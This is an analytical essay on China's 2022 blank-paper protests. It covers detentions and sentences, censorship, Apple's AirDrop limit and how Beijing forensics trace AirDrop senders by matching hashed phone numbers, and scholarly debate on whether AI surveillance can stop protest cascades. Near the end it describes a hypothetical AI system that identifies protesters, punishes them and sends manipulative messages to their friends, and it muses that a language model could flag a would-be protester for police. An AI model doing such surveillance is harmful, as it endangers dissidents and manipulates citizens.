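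Kamile, a 19-year-old Uyghur student in Henan, posted a video about the protests on WeChat, China's main messaging app. A court convicted her of "promoting extremism" in March 2023. Amnesty International's *Uyghur student released after serving sentence* (2026) describes her as one of only a few people known to have been convicted in connection with the protests, and attributes her severe sentence partly to her being Uyghur. That is plausible, given that Cao and her friends had marched in the capital and served only four months.

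Chen released his film, *Not the Foreign Force*, in November 2023 for the first anniversary of the protests. The title contradicts Chinese officials, who had blamed foreign forces for the unrest. Shanghai police arrested him on 28 November. According to *Chen Pinlin*, a profile by the Committee to Protect Journalists, the indictment accused him of spreading false information and of quoting insults to national leaders. He told his lawyer that his cell was so crowded he had to sleep on his side. Gan reported that his trial in January 2025 took three hours behind closed doors, and that the court sentenced him the same day.

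Yashar's imprisonment is less directly connected to the protests. At the Chengdu protest he knelt with a candle and sang a lament in Uyghur for the dead of Urumqi, and police held him for 21 days. He was under surveillance afterwards, and in the summer of 2023 he confronted men who were following him and posted videos of them online. Police from his home town in Xinjiang took him away on 9 August, the day after an international student games ended in Chengdu. The charges concerned "extremism". Radio Free Asia's *Uyghur rapper was imprisoned in China for ‘extremist’ lyrics, rights group says* (2025) reports that a court sentenced him in June 2024 and that his appeal failed. Amnesty International USA announced his release in August 2026 and warned that he may still face restrictions. The protest probably brought him to the attention of the police, but the stated grounds for his sentence were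 his songs and books.

Zeng, a mainland student in Hong Kong, is an even weaker example. She joined the A4 protests there, but Human Rights Watch attributes her sentence to a commemoration of the 1989 Tiananmen killings. Human Rights in China's *Zeng Yuxuan, Student Who Planned to Display Tiananmen Poster* (2024) reports that police arrested her before she could display anything. Richardson writes that Zeng "merely held up a blank piece of paper" and then faced a sedition charge, which makes it sound as if the paper was the offence. The Hong Kong Security Bureau's *SB's response to media enquiries* (2023) confirms that the city removed Zeng when her sentence ended. She then disappeared on the mainland, and Richardson still listed her among the jailed protesters two years later.

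The harshest reported sentence is Peng's, for a protest six weeks before the others. In July 2025, Chinese Human Rights Defenders relayed a report that a court had secretly sentenced him to nine years in prison for offences including arson and "picking quarrels". The group could not independently confirm the report but considers its source credible. If the term counts from his arrest, he will be in prison until October 2031.

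### The number of detentions

Richardson reports that more than 100 people are known to have been arrested. "Arrested" here probably includes anyone police took into custody, since far fewer people were formally arrested. Estimates from the first weeks are smaller and cover different groups. NPR and CNN each confirmed eight detentions, Xiao Li reports more than 20 disappearances in Beijing by Christmas Eve, and activists in the United States counted at least 40 across China.

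The true figure could be several times higher. Chinese Human Rights Defenders' early list has only one entry for Nanjing, a Tibetan student, with a note that police reportedly detained about 60 other protesters alongside her. If that is correct, the detentions in Nanjing that evening equal more than half of the known total.

The government has never published how many people it detained, and it made the cases hard to count. Police threatened families into silence, and Human Rights Watch reports that they also threatened lawyers who offered to help. Relatives who searched Chengdu's detention centres found no record of the detainees, and later heard that officials had replaced the detainees' names with code numbers. A night at a police station may also leave no public record.

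The known cases are also unlikely to be typical. Of the 38 entries on the early list, 23 are listed under Beijing, and several of these people were journalists or had studied at universities in Britain, Australia or the United States, and had friends who could speak to foreign reporters. The same list includes four Tibetan women who disappeared after the Chengdu protest and were reportedly undergoing "political reeducation", but their cases got much less attention abroad. People without such contacts may have fared worse than Cao, and we would be less likely to hear about it.

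Xiao Li writes that most of the people detained in the December arrests were free by early summer 2023, but that police had put them on a watch list and could detain them again at any time.

### Censorship, phone checks and AirDrop

Human Rights Watch reported that censors suspended accounts that had supported the protests and permanently removed one WeChat account for posting a picture of a blank sheet of paper. In Shanghai, police spent weeks stopping people in the street and checking their phones. An AFP reporter confirmed that officers had forcibly searched one protester's phone for foreign apps that China blocks. Many protesters deleted Telegram and the VPNs they used to get past China's internet controls.

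Apple restricted AirDrop soon after people had used it to spread Peng's slogans. On 9 November 2022 the company released an iPhone update whose notes mentioned only bug fixes and security, but Quartz reports that it also changed AirDrop on iPhones sold in mainland China. Owners could previously leave their phones open to files from "Everyone" indefinitely, but after the update the setting switched itself off after ten minutes.

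The AirDrop change came more than two weeks before the A4 protests, so it cannot have been a reaction to them. It seriously hindered leafleting, because a sender on the underground could now reach only strangers who had turned the setting on within the previous ten minutes. But Quartz overstates the effect when it says the A4 protesters had to manage without AirDrop, since people standing together in a crowd could still agree to switch it on.

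Bloomberg's *Apple limits iPhone file-sharing tool used for protests in China* (2022) reports that Apple said it wanted to reduce unwanted file sharing and would introduce the limit worldwide in the coming year. It did so that December. Plane passengers had used AirDrop to send obscene pictures and false threats, but Bloomberg's examples come from outside China, so they don't explain why Apple started there. Apple declined to comment on that choice. There is no public proof that Chinese officials asked for the change. The timing is suspicious, and Apple had previously removed apps at China's request, including Quartz's, but it could also have acted to avoid trouble before anyone asked.

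In June 2023 China's internet regulator published draft rules for short-range sharing services such as AirDrop. Providers would have to stop users from spreading illegal content, keep records and help the authorities with inspections. It is unclear whether the regulator adopted the rules.

By January 2024, police could trace some AirDrop senders after a message had been sent. *Beijing forensic institute cracks AirDrop transmission* (2024), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that passengers on the Beijing underground had complained about anonymous "inappropriate" messages. A forensic institute examined the logs of a recipient's iPhone and worked out the sender's phone number and email address. According to the city's justice bureau, this helped police identify several suspects.

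The institute could do this because of how AirDrop checks whether a sender is in the receiver's contacts. The sender's phone transmits a scrambled version of its owner's phone number or email address, and the receiving phone keeps a record of it. Nobody can unscramble the record directly, but the same number always produces the same result, so a computer can scramble every possible number in advance and look for a match. Chinese mobile numbers have eleven digits and begin with 1, so there are at most ten billion of them. Email addresses are harder to recover because there is no complete list of them. Researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt had warned Apple about this weakness in 2019.

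The announcement does not connect the technique to the A4 protests, and there is no evidence that police had it in November 2022. It also works only on a phone that received the file, so police still need a passenger to complain or an officer to seize the right phone.

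## What the episode shows about surveillance and revolt

The police could identify protesters within days but did not stop them from gathering. Four scholars who have tried to explain this agree that prevention failed and disagree mainly about how much difference better technology would have made.

### Why prevention failed

*After a Wave of Protests, China's Silent Crackdown* (Greitens 2022), written within weeks of the fire, distinguishes preventing protests from responding to them. Under Xi, officials were supposed to keep unrest from spreading between places or social groups. A senior security official said in 2019 that small issues should not leave the village and big ones should not leave the township. Zero-COVID undermined this effort by giving students, workers, Han and Uyghurs the same complaint, and for a while the number of posts seems to have overwhelmed the censors. But Greitens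 expected the same surveillance to help the police afterwards, when they would identify participants, put pressure on them through relatives and colleagues, and detain people where foreigners could not see.

The arrests largely support her claim. It is harder to show that they ended the protests, because the government dropped zero-COVID in the same two weeks, which removed most people's reason for protesting. Nobody knows how well the police would have handled the crowds if that reason had remained.

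Lynette Ong, writing in The China Project in December 2022, attributes the failure to the limited reach of monitoring. Monitoring by wardens and informants takes a lot of labour, so they can closely watch only selected people, usually those with a record. A red health code stops someone officials already suspect, but not an unknown person who walks to an open street. Ong thinks even Peng Lifa was probably not on a watch list. She also argues that the protests broke "a critical psychological threshold of fear" and would make China harder to govern, though she did not expect the regime to fall soon.

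Her account of monitoring has held up better than her prediction about fear. Recorded protests increased over the next three years, but most were about wages, homes and land, which people had protested about long before 2022. The arrests may also have frightened some people back into silence.

Pei told Cheung in 2024 that the system watches known threats and cannot foresee unknown ones. He also blames the timing, since the protests grew on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty, and officials in Shanghai had to wait for orders from Beijing, where the Politburo did not meet that day. He says copycats follow if the police don't crack down within 24 hours. The delay probably mattered, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the marches in Urumqi began on a Friday, and Shanghai police were using pepper spray before dawn on Sunday, yet people came back that night.

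Pei adds that the system works only while most people are fairly content. He thinks it might be overwhelmed if the share of people who are potential threats rose from 1% to 2%. He gives no calculation for this estimate, which assumes that people do most of the watching.

Weber (2025), in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, expects machines to take over much of that work. He still thinks the Communist Party will remain vulnerable, because its leaders will go on making blunders like zero-COVID and no technology can contain the anger that follows. His other example is from autumn 2024, when tens of thousands of students in Zhengzhou took up cycling 65 kilometres through the night to the old city of Kaifeng, many flying the national flag. Officials could watch the rides on cameras and from drones for weeks, but were still shocked by how popular they became. In early November, with bicycles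 clogging the highway, the authorities abruptly shut the rides down.

I don't think the bike rides prove as much as Weber wants them to. The cyclists weren't protesting, officials knew about the rides and let them go on, and the ban worked. Officials could see the crowd but misjudged it. Weber also mentions research finding that regimes that use digital repression last longer, which fits poorly with his conclusion.

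The important disagreement is about what AI could fix. Software can help if prevention failed because nobody was reading ordinary people's messages, but much less if the cause was a bad policy that had angered almost everyone.

Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, interviewed police in a southern Chinese city between August and October 2022, just before the protests. Officers could get phone locations with the city's permission, and this had become their favourite tool, but they needed authorisation from the province for WeChat data. Messages may reveal who is planning to go to a protest, but these officers had much easier access to locations, which help afterwards by revealing who went. The study covers only one city, but its findings fit Greitens's account well.

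### How a protest cascade starts and stops

Greitens notes that people in autocracies hide their resentment, so protests can grow in ways that surprise the authorities. The sociologist Mark Granovetter published the standard model of such cascades in 1978. In his model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be protesting before that person joins.

Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 goes out alone, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are in the street. If the police frighten only the person with threshold 1 into staying at home, the first person still goes out, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people, so the crowd stops at one.

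In general, let F(x) be the number of people whose threshold is x or lower. A crowd of x people grows as long as F(x) is greater than x, and stops when the two are equal. In the example, F(1) is 2 at first and falls to 1 once the second person is deterred.

In ordinary times, watching a few activists can be enough to prevent a mass protest. The police only have to frighten the few people who would go out early, and many of those have a record. When Peng Lifa protested on Sitong Bridge, no one joined him.

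A shared grievance makes a cascade harder to prevent. If the police keep the second person at home but the grievance lowers everyone else's threshold by one, the other 99 all join. If it lowers every threshold by ten, eleven people will go out without waiting for anybody, and the police must keep at least eleven at home to prevent a cascade. They also have to know which eleven. In November 2022 the early protesters included newcomers to activism like Cao Zhixin.

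The COVID controls helped create this grievance. The health code that stopped the Henan bank depositors also irritated everyone else daily. Blank paper further lowered the threshold for protest because, as Ong points out, it made defiance less risky. Videos helped too, because they showed a student in Beijing that people in Shanghai were also protesting.

The model's weakness is that nobody can measure thresholds in advance. It explains how prevention could work for decades and then fail in a weekend, but it would have been equally consistent with no protests that weekend.

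### What one case can show

The A4 protests only partly match the terms of the surveillance claim. They were a mass movement in geographical spread, but not in the share of the population that took part. Calling them a revolt is even less accurate, because few protesters openly demanded a new government, whatever the blank paper may have meant, and a government can end a lockdown without giving up power. Greitens and Ong also both note that there was no sign of a leadership split like the one that complicated the party's response in 1989.

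The protesters did succeed on their main demand, at least by bringing the reopening forward. They didn't win free speech or a new leader.

The surveillance of 2022 is also an imperfect guide to what AI now permits. People still had to read the reports and decide what they meant. Masks were normal that autumn, which made it easier to hide a face. But officials had the health code, and they lost most of the power it gave them when zero-COVID ended.

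Even a perfect match would not refute a claim about likelihood. Suppose, for illustration, the claim is that AI surveillance cuts the success rate of protest movements from 40% to 10%. If we picked one movement at random from a heavily watched country and it had succeeded, that would be decent evidence against the claim, because success would be four times as likely if surveillance made no difference.

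But people cite the A4 protests because they succeeded. If there were ten attempts under heavy surveillance, the chance of at least one success would be 65% if the claim is true and 99% if surveillance makes no difference. One success therefore counts against the claim by a factor of only about 1.5. Attempts are also hard to count, because when police deter the second person from joining, no crowd forms for anyone to record, and the successes of surveillance go mostly unseen.

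A single case is much better evidence against the claim that AI surveillance makes large protests impossible than against the weaker claim that it makes them less likely. Testing the weaker claim requires evidence from many places or many years.

### Face recognition and local unrest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), the best statistical study, matched 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from news reports, with a database of almost three million government purchases. Local police bought more face-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest. The technology's effect on unrest is therefore hard to measure, because the places with the most AI also tend to have the most unrest.

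The economists got round this by using the weather, which the police don't control. Certain weather conditions, combined with unrest elsewhere in China on the same day, make local unrest more likely. The same conditions led to less unrest where police already had more AI. An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much places typically differ) in police AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter. For AI and high-resolution cameras bought together, the cut was about half. Cameras alone didn't reduce unrest, and neither did AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools.

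This is real evidence that AI suppresses unrest, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% range for that "quarter" runs from roughly zero to a half on the study's basic estimate. Only about one in four of the episodes were protests, and the rest were public demands and threats, such as threats of a boycott. People whose participation depends on the weather are also probably not very determined. Beraja and colleagues do not think China's stability rests mainly on AI yet.

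The study measures how often unrest occurs but not whether it succeeds, which is the biggest gap in the evidence for the surveillance claim. Its data also end two years before the A4 protests, so they include no comparable grievance shared by the whole country.

### Public attitudes to surveillance

Surveillance could also provoke the resistance it is meant to prevent. Chen and Zhan tested this in March and April 2023 with two online experiments on 2,133 people, mostly young internet users. Everyone read about the benefits of surveillance for public safety and pandemic control. Some also read that the state used it to monitor citizens, to suppress dissent, or both, with examples that included the misuse of health codes against bank customers. Participants then rated four kinds of surveillance from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support).

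Average support was about 3.35 for cameras in public places, 2.7 for phone location tracking and 2.2 for monitoring what people do on their phones. Learning about both of the state's aims reduced support for public cameras by 4% and for location tracking by 11.6%. People were therefore least supportive of the kinds of surveillance that can follow an individual, which police also used against the A4 protesters.

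These are modest changes in opinion, not acts of resistance, despite the study's title. A person who moves from "support" to "oppose" on a questionnaire may be no more willing to face the police. Fear of being tracked could just as easily keep that person at home.

### Protests since 2022

Freedom House's protest counts show that surveillance has not stopped ordinary protest. Its *China Dissent Monitor 2025* records 5,343 protests and other acts of dissent that year, up 44% from 3,704 in 2024. The table compares third quarters, and I calculated its 2023 and 2025 figures from the percentage changes Freedom House published.

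| Third quarter | Recorded acts of dissent |
|---|---|
| 2023 | about 740 |
| 2024 | 937 |
| 2025 | about 1,400 |
| 2026 | 948 |

The 2026 figure comes from *中國「異見」遍地開花！* by 吳 (2026), a report on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. The fall may not mean that people protested less. In February 2026 China's internet regulator told platforms to remove or hide posts that incite "negative feelings". In *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026), Freedom House estimates that protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, then dropped by half, and it suspects that censorship explains much of the fall in its own count. Similarly, the earlier increase may partly reflect better searching.

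Censorship on this scale could prevent protests as well as hide them. In Granovetter's model, people decide whether to join a protest based on how many others they believe are protesting, so a censor who removes half the videos makes every crowd look smaller and could keep people from joining.

Most of the recorded protests would not trouble the leadership much. In the third quarter of 2026, workers led 44% of them and homeowners 27%. At least 28 times since 2024, harm to one person or a few has brought out hundreds of people, usually against local officials. These are the cases closest to the Urumqi fire. Many A4 protests were about the same size, but in 2022 they took place in many cities at once, over the same policy.

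In August 2025, Qi Hong staged a protest in Chongqing that needed no crowd. He projected slogans against the Communist Party onto a building at night, controlling the projector from Britain, where he had already taken his family. Police took about 50 minutes to find the projector and switch it off. Surveillance did not prevent the protest or let the police catch Qi, but he had to leave the country to avoid arrest, which few people can do.

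### Language models in policing

Chinese police have gained new tools since 2022, above all language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Weber writes that these models can let police search hundreds of thousands of cameras for someone described as, for example, a person in a green hoodie. In March 2025 the computer maker Lenovo introduced a city-management system in which one AI program directs others and can carry out decisions as well as suggest them. Yichang and Wuyishan were the first two cities to get it.

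Weber imagines an officer telling such a system to make sure a protest doesn't happen again. In this scenario, the software identifies everyone who took part, bars them from public transport for two days and sends messages to turn their friends against them. In practice, humans still set the goals and approve the crucial decisions, and Weber quotes a police maxim, "digital assistants, not digital deciders".

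The newest reports describe ambitious uses of AI but don't measure results. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) describes a police-equipment fair in Beijing in June where firms offered cameras that supposedly detect a suspect's vital signs and even "core motivation". These are sales claims, and the one about motivation sounds very doubtful. The *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (Human Rights in China, 2026) covers a statement by the American AI company Anthropic that it had disrupted a suspected Chinese government-aligned intelligence operation that misused its Claude models from December 2025. This suggests that such operators find language models useful, though intelligence work differs from policing a crowd.

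Lopez and Ottinger (2026), in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, argue that only AI could supply enough labour to enforce a law that regulates even what parents teach their children about ethnic unity. Mei (2026), in *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, warns that the party's growing reliance on AI may create new vulnerabilities while it removes old ones. Weber suggests two: police may come to trust systems they don't understand, and citizens who believe that Beijing sees everything may start blaming Beijing instead of local officials.

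Language models could ease the shortage of human attention that limited prevention in 2022, but they would also raise false alarms. If software had assessed everyone in China that November and wrongly flagged 1%, it would have added 14 million suspects, more than Pei estimates were on all the existing watch lists. That would have roughly doubled the number of people to watch, and Pei thinks the system might fail if that number doubled.

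Still, an automated warning costs far less than a visit from a warden, and police need to deter only enough early joiners to stop a cascade. If the police had access to the group chat where Cao Zhixin asked about the legal risk of the Beijing vigil, a language model could have flagged her question, and an officer could have phoned her before she left home.
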